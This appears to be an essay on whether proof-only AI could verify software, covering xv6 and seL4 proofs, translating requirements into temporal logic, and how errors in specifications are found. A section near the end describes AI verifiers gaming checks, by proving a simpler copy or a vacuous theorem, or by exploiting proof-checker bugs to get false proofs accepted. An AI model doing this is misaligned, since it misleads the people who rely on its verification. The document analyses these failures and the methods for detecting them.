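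Sledgehammer, in the last row, is the closest to a proof-only system. It has no general knowledge, including of operating systems, yet it proved 40.3% of He and colleagues' theorems by itself. These were mostly the easier theorems and account for only 15% of the lines of human proof, but Sledgehammer still did better than GPT-4o with Selene's prompts.

He and colleagues also compared their models before and after training on seL4. With the same search and without Sledgehammer, Mistral-7B proved 0.0% of the theorems before this training and 59.8% after it. General knowledge was clearly not enough, but it may still have helped. The model might have learned less from the seL4 proofs if it had not already been trained on a great deal of code and mathematics. Testing this would require training the same network on formal proofs alone.

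Some systems come closer to proof-only AI. TacticToe and Proverbot9001, which He and colleagues mention, learned to predict proof steps from existing formal proofs before large language models became common. GPT-f, an early language-model prover by Polu and Sutskever (2020), is a more useful comparison because they trained it on Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, both with and without earlier training on ordinary text. The earlier training helped considerably, and mathematical text helped more than general web pages. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from mathematics written in ordinary language, which a strict proof-only system might not be allowed to read either.

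None of these systems has verified anything like a new kernel. A much larger system might be able to, since mathematicians' libraries have grown and a prover can generate its own practice problems, but there is no direct evidence of this yet.

### Whether intermediate specifications need knowledge of the world

If a proof-only system were given the compiled xv6 kernel, the RISC-V model and the theorem about the console, could it find the thousands of intermediate specifications by itself?

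In principle, a computer could find the proof by listing every possible text in order of length and giving each one to the proof checker. If the theorem has a proof, the computer will eventually reach it, along with every lemma and invariant it contains. Whether an invariant holds depends only on the code and the model, not on facts about users or disks. This method would take far too long to use, but it shows that finding a proof is hard because the search is large, not because evidence is missing.

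The xv6 proof provides an example of such a search. Before changing the disk, the kernel records the changes in a log of limited size, so each file operation must stay within a fixed limit on blocks. An early specification counted every write to the log. The proof failed because the kernel sometimes writes the same block repeatedly, and the log stores it only once. A revised specification tracked which blocks an operation had already logged. Another case failed until the count also included blocks that other operations had logged. Each correction followed from the code and the failed proof, and nobody had to examine a disk or ask a user.

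The first argument for the other side is that the abstractions depended on human experience. The people who wrote the specifications knew what files and directories are from using them, and this helped them simplify the specifications. A system given only numbered blocks might search for a very long time before it came up with the idea of a file.

The agents also had knowledge of files, but they still wrote specifications about disk blocks. The two researchers mainly added experience with proofs. Their plan for the file system followed earlier work, including Perennial, a verification framework that both had helped to create. A proof-only system could learn such patterns from a library of formal proofs, if the library included verified software. The abstract file system in the xv6 proof is also a fairly simple mathematical object. It maps each file number to some bytes, a table of names,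 or a device. Mathematicians regularly invent more complicated structures without evidence about the world.

Knowledge of the world matters more when a proof fails because the statement is false. The prover may then have to change the lemma, the code, the hardware model or the theorem, and any of these changes can restore consistency. When the page-table proof failed, the kernel team corrected the fault in the RISC-V model rather than trying to work around it, and the model's developers agreed. As with the contradiction in Arm's manual, a proof-only system could have reported the conflict but not resolved it.

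A specification can also be intermediate for one purpose and top-level for another. In the proof about "hello world", the specifications of the system calls are only steps towards the conclusion. But someone who writes a new program for xv6 relies on the same specifications to know what the kernel does. For that person, it matters that killing process 0 doesn't destroy an unrelated process later, even though the theorem about the console could have been true either way.

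## Whether translating informal requirements takes general knowledge of the world

The people who specified seL4 and xv6 already knew what an operating system should do. On most projects, the requirements are written in ordinary English, and someone has to translate them into logic before a prover can use them. Researchers call this autoformalization when a machine does it. A fairly narrow program could do the translation and pass the result to a proof-only system if the job takes only grammar and a list of terms. But if it takes general knowledge of the world, the project also needs a person, or an AI that knows a great deal besides mathematics.

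### A train door in temporal logic

Take the requirement "the door must not open while the train is moving". Engineers often express such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a system may behave over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an endless sequence of states. Besides "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), the logic has four main operators:

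- G p: p is true now and in every later state.
- F p: p is true now or in some later state.
- X p: p is true in the next state.
- p U q: q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that.

Let m mean that the train is moving and o that the door is open. The obvious translation is:

> A: G(m → ¬o)

This requires the door to be closed in every state in which the train is moving. But the English sentence is about a door that *opens*, which is a change from closed in one state to open in the next. A more literal translation is:

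> B: G(m → ¬(¬o ∧ X o))

The two formulas disagree about both of these traces:

| Trace | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The train is stopped with its door open, then moves with the door open, then stops for good with the door open. | false | true |
| The train is moving with its door closed, then stops for good with the door open. | true | false |

Formula B allows the train to leave with an open door, because the door never goes from closed to open. It also forbids an ordinary arrival if the door opens in the same step as the train stops. A proof-only system could find both traces by itself and report that the formulas differ, but it would have no basis for choosing formula A. People prefer A because the rule is meant to keep passengers from falling out, and passengers can fall through a door that was already open when the train left.

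The sentence leaves other choices open too:

| Question | Possible answers | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which door? | The outside passenger doors, every outside door, or also the doors between carriages | A plan of the train, and what happens to someone who goes through each door |
| What counts as moving? | Any speed above zero, or any speed above a small limit | How the speed sensor behaves near zero, and at what speed people get hurt |
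| What happens in an emergency? | No exception, an exception when someone pulls the emergency handle, or an exception only at low speed | How fires spread on trains, how often people pull the handle for no good reason, and the railway's rules |

Suppose the speed sensor sometimes reports a tiny speed when the train is standing still. If "moving" means any reading above zero, the doors may stay locked at the platform. If it means a reading above 3 km/h, a door may open while the train is still rolling to a stop.

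Let e mean that someone has pulled the emergency handle. The formula G((m ∧ ¬e) → ¬o) lets the doors open at any speed once e is true. A more cautious engineer could keep A and add G(e → F ¬m), so that the train always stops after someone pulls the handle. F sets no deadline, so the train could take an hour to stop. Even with a deadline, the rule might be bad in a long tunnel, where it is often safer for a burning train to keep going until it is outside. All of these formulas are consistent, and a prover could work with any of them.

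### Why the choices might depend on any fact

Someone trying to list everything relevant to train doors might easily leave out tunnels. According to one strong thesis, any list of facts drawn up in advance will omit something needed to settle some choice, so a translator needs a general model of the world.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that translating between ordinary languages takes general knowledge of the world. His example is a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the enclosure without hesitation because they know roughly how big pens and toy boxes are.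 Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

Other researchers hoped that a computer could choose the right meaning by looking at the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered with two more sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, so a program that looks only at which words occur together will give "pen" the same meaning in both.

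His colleagues also suggested giving the computer the facts it needed. Bar-Hillel replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. He admitted that a computer might infer such facts instead of storing them, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it do so when a person would.

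The chairs example is the weakest part of his argument when applied to proof-only AI, because inferring "fewer than ten" from "exactly eight" is what such a system does best. The toy box example is harder for it, because the size of a playpen can't be derived from mathematics.

McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, discusses a related difficulty, the qualification problem. Suppose someone wants to state exactly when a person can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions the list includes, someone can think of another. The rule that the doors may open once the train has stopped at a platform has the same problem. The platform may be shorter than the train, on fire, or on the side opposite the doors.

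McCarthy's solution, circumscription, is a formal way of assuming that there are no exceptions other than the known ones. One can write "ab" for "something is abnormal" and state:

> stopped ∧ ¬ab → safe to open
>
> short platform → ab

Circumscription then assumes that ab is false unless the stated facts make it true. If the train has stopped and nothing suggests a short platform, we can conclude that the doors are safe to open. If somebody later adds that stopping on a bridge is abnormal, that conclusion no longer follows for a train stopped on a bridge.

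This reasoning is precise enough for a proof-only system. But McCarthy describes its conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. He suggests that a cautious program could look for more facts before acting on these conclusions, but a proof-only system can search only the formal statements it receives.

### How far modern translators answer Bar-Hillel

Bar-Hillel was wrong about what programs could do. Current language models usually translate "pen" correctly in his story. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sentence is famous and their training data probably includes many discussions of it. But they also do well on Winograd schemas, puzzles designed to defeat programs that rely on nearby words. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes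 from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, a model trained on similar puzzles could answer about 90% of the original set, although word associations helped with some of them.

The models succeed because they have something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought was impossible. They learned facts about boxes, pens and suitcases from an enormous amount of text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia. Their success refutes his conclusion that machines could not translate well, but supports his premise that translating takes knowledge of more than language. A proof-only system isn't trained on this text, so his argument still applies to it.

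Bar-Hillel was also asking for translations as good as a qualified human's, with no human editor. In an early reply to the "pen" sentence, Masterman (1959) defended the more modest goal of "reasonably idiomatic" machine translation. A reader of a translated novel can cope with an occasional strange sentence, but Bar-Hillel's standard seems more appropriate for specifications, because one wrong word can produce a valid proof about the wrong thing. Bar-Hillel granted that a given scientific article might not contain any sentences like his, but argued that a human has to check the output as long as they occur sometimes. He also warned against assuming that a method that does 80% of the work is nearly finished, since the rest can take many times as much effort.

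### Glossaries and restricted languages

The opposing thesis is that a narrow translator is enough if people supply the knowledge in advance. For the train, a glossary could define "moving" as a sensor reading above 3 km/h and "door" as any of the eight outside passenger doors. A system model could list the signals the door controller can read and the commands it can give. If the writers also keep to a restricted form of English, the translator needs to know only grammar.

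EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009, is a mild restriction of this kind. It gives writers a few sentence patterns, in which "while" introduces a state, "when" an event, "if … then" an unwanted situation, and "where" an optional feature. The train requirement could become "While the train is moving, the door controller shall keep every passenger door closed." This wording makes clear that formula A is the right one and that the door controller is responsible. But EARS sentences are still English, and someone still has to define "moving".

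NASA's requirements tool, FRET, is stricter. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, explain that it accepts a structured language called FRETish and translates it into temporal logic with time limits. Other tools can then check, for example, whether any system could meet the requirements. In FRETish, the train requirement might be:

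> In moving mode the door_controller shall always satisfy !door_open

The exclamation mark means "not". Each part of the sentence has a fixed formal meaning, so changing "always" to "eventually" changes the formula in a predictable way. FRET needs no knowledge of trains to do this, and would translate a nonsensical sentence of the same form just as well. The people who write the sentence have already done the part that takes understanding. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that writers need training in such a language, including the unusual cases that don't fit its templates.

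Bar-Hillel had doubts about the special glossaries that translators were already using for particular sciences. If a Russian word has the same English translation in nearly every chemistry paper, the glossary will give that translation even in the rare paper where it is wrong. The result will still make sense, so the human editor may have no chance to notice the mistake. Similarly, a railway glossary that defines "door" as an outside passenger door might suit forty requirements but be wrong for one about the fire doors between carriages.

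Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan survey this research in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* and find that language models do better on small, well-defined tasks than on whole specifications. They propose giving the model a domain ontology, a structured description of a field's concepts and how they relate, and having people review the results. This is close to the narrow thesis, except that they expect people to stay involved after supplying the knowledge.

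*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to translate requirements with fairly small language models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, so that companies can run them on their own computers. For each requirement, the system looks for similar sentences in a collection of 137 examples with known formulas. Specific terms in these examples are replaced with placeholders such as "atom_1", so the examples show the model how requirements are structured but contain no facts about trains or hospitals. The model then writes a formula, a grammar filter restricts it to valid LTL, and a solver checks whether all the formulas can be true together.

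On 70 test sentences, the best combination of these aids raised the share of correct formulas from 7.1% to 40.0% for Mistral-7B, a small model, and from 68.5% to 78.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Both are general language models, so the result does not show that a system without general knowledge could translate the sentences. But the aids dealt with logic and phrasing, and they greatly improved the weaker model's results.

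### What three experiments gave the models

Three other studies from 2026 tested larger models on different kinds of translation. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models single sentences from real requirements documents to translate into LTL. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues started from whole descriptions of robots working with people. Their pipeline extracts the requirements, discards those that the formal model can't express, and translates the rest into queries for UPPAAL, a tool that can simulate a system many times to estimate how likely an event is within a time limit. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali translated sentences about Java methods into assertions, which are conditions that a program can check while it runs.

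| Study | Data | What the prompt supplied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements, 6 models, 5 attempts each | Two examples and the notation, but no glossary | The best model, GPT 5.2, was right in 83% of attempts |
| Tagliaferro and colleagues | 3 robot scenarios with 71 requirements, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The query grammar, the limits of the formal model, and rules for matching terms to it | 77.8% of the final queries were right |
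| Liu and colleagues | 541 sentences about 22 Java classes, several models | The names and documentation of the relevant methods | The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right at its first attempt on 90.6% of a sample of 96 |

The studies' scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and the help the models received differed so much. None of the studies removed the models' general knowledge, so they can only suggest how much of it the models needed. That amount seems to differ between translating a stated requirement, resolving its ambiguity, and noticing an unstated requirement.

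### Translating a stated requirement

In the experiment by Newcomb and Ochoa, the hardest sentence allowed a manual override of an automatic mode except during "EMCON and HERO conditions". Only 17% of attempts were right. One typical answer was:

> G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here a means that someone has selected the automatic mode, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that the system permits the override. When e is true, the "if" part is false, so the implication is true whatever p is. The formula therefore allows the override in exactly the situations where the sentence forbids it.

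Avoiding this mistake takes an understanding of implication rather than knowledge of the world, and a system trained on mathematics should be good at it. Many of the other mistakes were similar. The researchers counted 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement and 23 that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. In 29, the model had defined one of the basic statements badly, for example by using one letter to stand for several conditions. The researchers suggest that supplying these statements in advance might help, but they didn't test this.

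Andresel and colleagues found that irrelevant words could affect a translation. "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every order is eventually shipped" have the same structure, so they should produce the same formula with different letters. Without retrieved examples, the grammar filter or feedback from a parser, Qwen2.5-14B translated three of six such sentences correctly. For the other three, including the one about shipping, it wrote formulas like GF shipped, which requires shipping to happen again and again forever, even if nobody orders anything. With all three aids, it translated all six correctly.

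General knowledge can even do harm. Liu and colleagues included 66 sentences that deliberately made false or misleading claims about a method. The models had to translate each claim faithfully so that a test could expose it. GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, translated 54.5% of these sentences correctly at its first attempt, compared with 85.3% of the main set. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 75.0% on the main set to 16.7%. Liu and colleagues think the models are biased towards assertions that look valid. A model that has learned how lists normally behave may correct a false claim instead of translating it. The false sentences may also just be harder to understand, but a translator without general knowledge of lists would not make such corrections.

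In the robot study, Tagliaferro and colleagues gave their model the most help at the translation stage, where they supplied a list of correct requirements, the grammar, and rules for expressing each idea in the formal model. Of the 72 queries the model wrote, 69 were valid UPPAAL code and 25 were identical to the researchers' own. A language model classified another 31 as equivalent, which brought the share of identical or equivalent queries to 77.8%. That share depends heavily on its classifications, because it accepted all 25 of the valid but different queries in a factory scenario and only 3 of 12 in a guided-transport scenario.

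The narrow thesis is mostly right for this task. FRET shows that a program with no knowledge of the subject can translate a requirement perfectly when people have defined the terms and the sentence has one clear meaning. Free English is harder to translate, but most of the documented failures were errors in logic and grammar.

### Resolving ambiguity

Knowing more about the world does not help resolve some ambiguities. A benchmark that Andresel and colleagues used contains the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually," in which the letters don't refer to anything. It could mean that c must follow whenever at least one of a and b is false, or only when both are false.

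The benchmark's creators had chosen the reading in which at least one is false. LTLGuard produced that reading when its collection included a nearly identical example, and the other reading when it didn't. When the researchers changed the formula stored with that example, LTLGuard's answer changed too. Across the benchmark's 36 sentences, removing the overlapping examples reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 50.0%. The lower figure rises to 63.9% if other plausible readings also count as correct. A company could store examples of how its own engineers use "and … not" or "followed by", which would settle many ambiguities without a world model.

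Translating the override sentence does take general knowledge, because "during EMCON and HERO conditions" could mean during either one or only when both apply. In military usage, EMCON means restricting radio and other emissions, usually to avoid detection, and HERO refers to the danger that radio energy could set off explosives. Each is a good reason by itself to restrict a transmitter, so "either" is almost certainly right. Newcomb and Ochoa say that the exact meanings of the terms don't matter for the formula, which is nearly true, but resolving the ambiguity depends on knowing roughly what they mean. This is the same argument Bar-Hillel made with his toy box example. A glossary that only expanded the acronyms would help a reader who knew why emissions and explosives matter, but would not be much use to a proof-only system.

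A narrow translator can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement. Monty, a system that Liu and colleagues built, has a model write several versions of an assertion. It filters them with automatic tests and by comparing the original sentence with an English description of each version. If the remaining versions include both a likely one that passes the tests and a likely one that fails them, Monty looks for a case where the two differ. For example, one sentence was about inserting an item into a list and finding it at the same position afterwards. Two versions differed only when the item was null, Java's value for "nothing". Monty can then ask the user what should happen in that case, and the user doesn't have to read either formula.

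In the tests, a program that had the correct assertion answered these questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. The questions were also rarely useful. With GPT-oss, Monty had a question to ask and at least one of the two versions was right in only 15 of 541 tasks. A language model that was given the correct assertion wrote most of the English sentences, and a researcher who was trying to capture a given assertion wrote the rest. Ordinary requirements come from people who may not have decided what they mean, so their requirements would probably lead to more questions.

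A proof-only system could do the mathematical part of this. Given formulas A and B for the train door, it could produce the trace in which the train leaves with its door open, and a person could say that this is unacceptable. The person would supply knowledge only when a particular choice needed it, so nobody would have to write down general knowledge in advance. Something still has to produce both formulas, though. A grammar can show that "and … not" has two readings, but it can't show that "moving" is unclear at 2 km/h, because that ambiguity comes from how trains stop.

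The strong thesis is therefore right that resolving ambiguity can depend on facts nobody thought to list. But the translator doesn't have to know those facts if it can recognize that there is a choice to make and ask someone who does know them.

### Noticing a requirement nobody stated

Formula A is true of a train whose doors never open, and of a train that opens its doors on the side away from the platform. A perfect translation of the original sentence would still have both problems, and neither comes from ambiguity in that sentence.

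The robot study comes closest to testing whether a model can identify such gaps, although this wasn't its purpose. Tagliaferro and colleagues listed 71 requirements for their three scenarios by hand. From the scenario descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 55 requirements and missed 28 of the 71 altogether. It often left out conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantee that a task finishes, or detect failures. In the guided-transport scenario, it missed limits such as the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue, though it had included them in the other two.

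The 77.8% in the table doesn't include these omissions, because the researchers tested each stage on the correct output of the previous one. The model found 60.6% of the requirements, kept 94.2% of the usable ones at the filtering stage, and translated 77.8% correctly. If the errors were independent, about 44% of the usable requirements would make it through all three stages correctly.

The model also added plausible requirements that weren't in the text. These included that a coffee delivery robot must identify employees and that a robot that follows a person must keep a safe distance. The researchers count these as mistakes, which is fair because the task was to extract what the description contained. But an engineer might find the safe-distance requirement useful. Scoring these additions properly would require asking the people who wanted the robots, which the study didn't do.

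The same tendency to add what is normally true caused problems when the task was to translate a false claim about a list. A project could address this by using a general model to suggest missing requirements and a narrow translator to formalize the ones people accept.

A narrow system can find some gaps by itself. If the train specification mentions speed, the emergency handle and the doors, a prover can list every combination that the requirements leave unrestricted. For example, it could find that no requirement covers what the doors should do when the train has stopped and someone has pulled the handle. The "if … then" pattern in EARS also helps by prompting writers to think about unwanted situations. But the prover can't find gaps involving the platform side if the specification has no term for it, and writers using the EARS pattern still need to know about railways to think of those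 situations.

The strong thesis is mostly right about missing requirements, since a missing requirement may depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the document, the glossary or the system model. It goes too far if it means that each new project has to start from general knowledge. Railways have long lists of known hazards, and a narrow system could check a specification against such a list if somebody had formalized the list. A good list would include train doors that open on the wrong side, because passengers have stepped out of them onto the tracks.

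## Errors in specifications and how they are found

After people list their requirements and translate them into logic, the resulting specification can still contain mistakes that a proof won't reveal. Researchers have looked for these mistakes in verified compilers and servers and developed several ways to catch them. How much of this checking a proof-only system could do depends on the kind of mistake.

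### Four kinds of error

A simple function called clamp can illustrate all four. It receives a number x and two limits, lo and hi. It should return x if x lies between the limits, and otherwise the nearer limit. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, a page about a tool for checking TypeScript specifications, has a sample specification for clamp that amounts to this:

> If lo ≤ hi, the result is at least lo and at most hi.

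This specification is *too weak*, meaning it permits behaviour nobody wants. A program that always returns `lo` would satisfy it, because the specification doesn't relate the result to `x`.

Without the condition lo ≤ hi, the specification would be *inconsistent*, and no program could meet it. If lo were 10 and hi were 3, the result would have to be at least 10 and at most 3.

A specification is *vacuous* if every program meets it, usually because its assumptions never hold. For example, if someone mistypes the assumption about the limits as "lo < hi and hi < lo", no pair of limits satisfies it, so even a program that always returns 7 meets the specification.

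A specification can also be precise but wrong about the world or about what people need. Suppose a corrected specification gives the right result of clamp in every case, and a hospital uses the function to keep a pump's dose between 1 and 10 units an hour. If a nurse enters 0 to stop the drug, the pump will deliver 1 unit an hour. The logic is correct, and only someone who knows why nurses enter 0 can see the mistake.

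If the requirements on a program contradict each other, people find out when they try to write the program, because no proof will succeed. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because they make every proof succeed. Weak specifications also make proofs easier, so a quick success can be a sign of either problem.

### Bugs in a verified compiler

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared checksums of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined and doesn't depend on another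 52 that the standard leaves to the compiler.

Tests of 11 compilers found more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert also had bugs, but only in its unverified front end and its model of PowerPC processors. Six bugs in the front end produced wrong code. One affected the expression "-1 <= (1 && x)". The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert's output treated it as false. Two more bugs came from the PowerPC model, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor cannot represent. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that handles CompCert's output, would reject such numbers, and it did.

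In about six CPU-years of searching, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler had them. CompCert's developers had meanwhile extended the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs.

This is good evidence for verification, though Csmith never generated floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions. Comparing compilers also can't reveal a mistake they all share. The PowerPC bugs are a small example of a specification that was precise but wrong about the world.

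### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that it continues to work if one of them fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three systems of this kind: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

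| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to ignore repeated requests |
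| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Protocols for coordinating servers are notoriously hard to get right, so the last row is impressive. But the systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to reliably estimate proportions for verified software in general.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code all involved a mismatch between what that code did and what the verified part assumed. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an update arrived a second time, the server could apply it again and overwrite newer data. This can be called a bug in unverified code or, in Jackson and Zave's terms, a false domain assumption. If all 11 count as false domain assumptions, then 13 of the 16 bugs involved a formal description that didn't match something outside the proof.

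IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once. A client that gets no reply will send its request again. If the request is to add 1 to a counter and the server carries it out twice, the total is wrong. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification.

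The other specification error was in a Chapar test program meant to check that anyone who could see a new post could also see its photo. The programmer had typed "post" instead of "photo", so the test could never fail because it only repeated a condition the program had already checked.

### Failures outside AI-written proofs

AI-verified software has had similar problems. An April 2026 post on kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library with AI-written proofs in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up when it learned the code was verified, and then had Claude attack the library. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of unusual inputs, overnight. According to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors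 in the library's own code.

Claude did find two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program unusable, and no specification ruled this out. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs depend. In bumbledraven's Hacker News discussion, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a reader objected to the title because no proven code had failed. The objection is correct, but anyone running the program was exposed to both bugs.

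Proof checkers can also be wrong. In July 2026, someone published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to a security advisory from Openwall (2026). A researcher identified the bug three days after the disproof appeared, and Lean's creator submitted a fix the same day. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which made Lean show a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

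These bugs were in the trusted base but not in a specification. They are alarming if an AI is looking for ways to get false proofs accepted, but fixing the checker protects every later proof. No similar fix exists for specifications, because each one can be wrong in its own way.

### Why a checked proof can still be poor work

Formal proofs exclude invalid reasoning, but an AI verifying code can still be careless about what it proves. For example, it might prove that a program gives the right answer if it finishes, which is true of any program that runs forever. Or it might find the original program too complicated, write a simpler copy, and verify the copy, leaving the bugs in the original. The vacuous crash theorem in xv6 and the forgetful attackers in VEIL were mistakes of this general kind, and the proof checker accepted the crash theorem.

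An AI can also write formal text that looks professional but is not much use. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, describes a 2025 seminar where Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed compared how people and AI agents designed search-and-rescue drones. Both had to turn loose goals into increasingly formal descriptions. The AI agents wrote well-formed descriptions, but they settled details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. A proof checker would not have caught either fault. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". His findings were preliminary, and newer agents may do better.

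### Checks that a prover can run

The simplest check is to ask a solver for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. For clamp, x = 5, lo = 0 and hi = 10 is such an example. For the mistyped condition, the solver can prove that no example exists, so the specification is vacuous. Another check is whether a test could ever fail, which would have caught the mistake in Chapar. These checks need no knowledge of the world, but a specification can pass them and still be wrong. The first crash theorem for xv6 would have passed, because some computers do restart with a fresh disk.

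A second method is to damage the code and see whether the proof notices. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically for programs in Dafny, the language of IronFleet:

1. Start with a program that passes verification.
2. Make a small change, such as deleting a statement, altering part of a condition, or blocking an update to stored data.
3. Run the verifier again.
4. If the program still passes, report the change to the developers.

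If a program still passes verification after a statement is deleted, the specification may be missing a requirement. But the statement may only have made the program faster, so someone has to judge whether its loss matters. Deleting statements also can't reveal a feature that is missing from both the code and the specification. For example, if clamp always returned lo, it would have no code for handling x, and so nothing useful to delete.

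One can also try to prove properties that should follow from the specification. For example, people expect clamp to leave x unchanged if x is between the limits. The sample specification doesn't imply this, and a prover can find a counterexample in which x is 5, the limits are 0 and 10, and the result is 0. This check uses only the specification, so it can expose a gap even if the current code behaves correctly.

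A proof-only system could suggest some of these consequences. Mathematicians often ask whether applying a function twice has the same effect as applying it once. This is true of a correct clamp, but the sample specification also allows a program that turns 0 into 10 and 10 into 0. The system could report that the specification allows this program, as a surprising consequence, without any information about what clamp is for. It would be much less likely to check whether a nurse can stop a pump.

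### Checks that need more than a prover

Some specifications are executable, meaning that a computer can run them or test whether they accept a given result. A developer chooses an input, gets the permitted results, and compares them with what should happen. With x = 5 and limits of 0 and 10, a computer can list the results that the sample specification accepts, which are all 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10. Only someone who knows the purpose of clamp can tell that ten of them are wrong.

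Testing a specification against the real system can expose false assumptions, as it did for models of processors. To test whether the connecting code behaved as the verified part required, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a fuzzer that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes, and makes requests to the operating system fail. Their full set of tools, including the one that damages code, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A prover could have helped generate test cases, but someone had to know how networks and disks can behave.

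Back-translation is a newer method. An AI translates the formal text into English, and then someone or something compares the result with the original requirement. *New open tool*, a February 2026 announcement of a program called claimcheck, presents this as a way to narrow the "intent gap" between what people prove and what they meant to prove. The documentation in Socket's *claimcheck* describes the default procedure:

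1. Someone supplies a list of requirements and the Dafny lemma that is supposed to cover each one.
2. One language model translates the lemmas into English without seeing the requirements.
3. A second model compares each translation with its requirement.
4. The program marks each lemma as confirmed or disputed.

Hiding the requirement is meant to stop the first model from reading the expected meaning into the lemma. For the sample clamp specification, an accurate translation would state only that the result lies between the limits. It wouldn't mention x, which should lead the second model to flag a possible error.

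The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, including eight lemmas they had deliberately made too weak, too narrow or trivially true. The default procedure was right in 104 of 108 judgments over three runs, or 96.3%. A single model doing both steps in one prompt was right 86.1% of the time, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, 69.4%.

These scores are less informative than they look, because a program that confirmed every lemma would have scored 77.8% if the other 28 lemmas were sound. The documentation also doesn't identify which judgments were wrong. If all four of the default procedure's mistakes were bad lemmas that it confirmed, it missed one in six. The three versions differed in more than whether the model was given the requirement, so the test doesn't show how much hiding the requirement helped.

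Monty, the system from Liu and colleagues, also uses back-translation, but has a model compare the two English texts clause by clause. In the list-insertion example, one candidate covered only positions "less than the list size", which leaves out adding an item at the end. The model gave the candidate a low score because of this omission. Together with automatic tests, this filtering raised the share of returned assertions that were correct from 75% to 91.6% for one smaller model.

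Back-translation needs a system that understands ordinary language, so a proof-only system couldn't do it. Back-translation also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as that a nurse must be able to stop the pump.

### Two consistent specifications

Participants in the seminar described by Chechik and colleagues noted that some qualities of a specification are purely formal, while others depend on an informal understanding of its subject. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what the user intended.

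In IronFleet, one specification would require the library to carry out each request exactly once, while another would leave repeated requests to the application. Both are consistent, and programs can meet either. A prover could show that a counter might go up twice under the weaker specification, but the developers already knew this. They replied that the application could remove the duplicates and that they had never meant to promise more. Fonseca and colleagues thought that most applications would expect the library to remove them. The two groups agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what users would rely on, which one could investigate by asking users or reading their code. The developers kept the weaker specification and added a comment to explain it.

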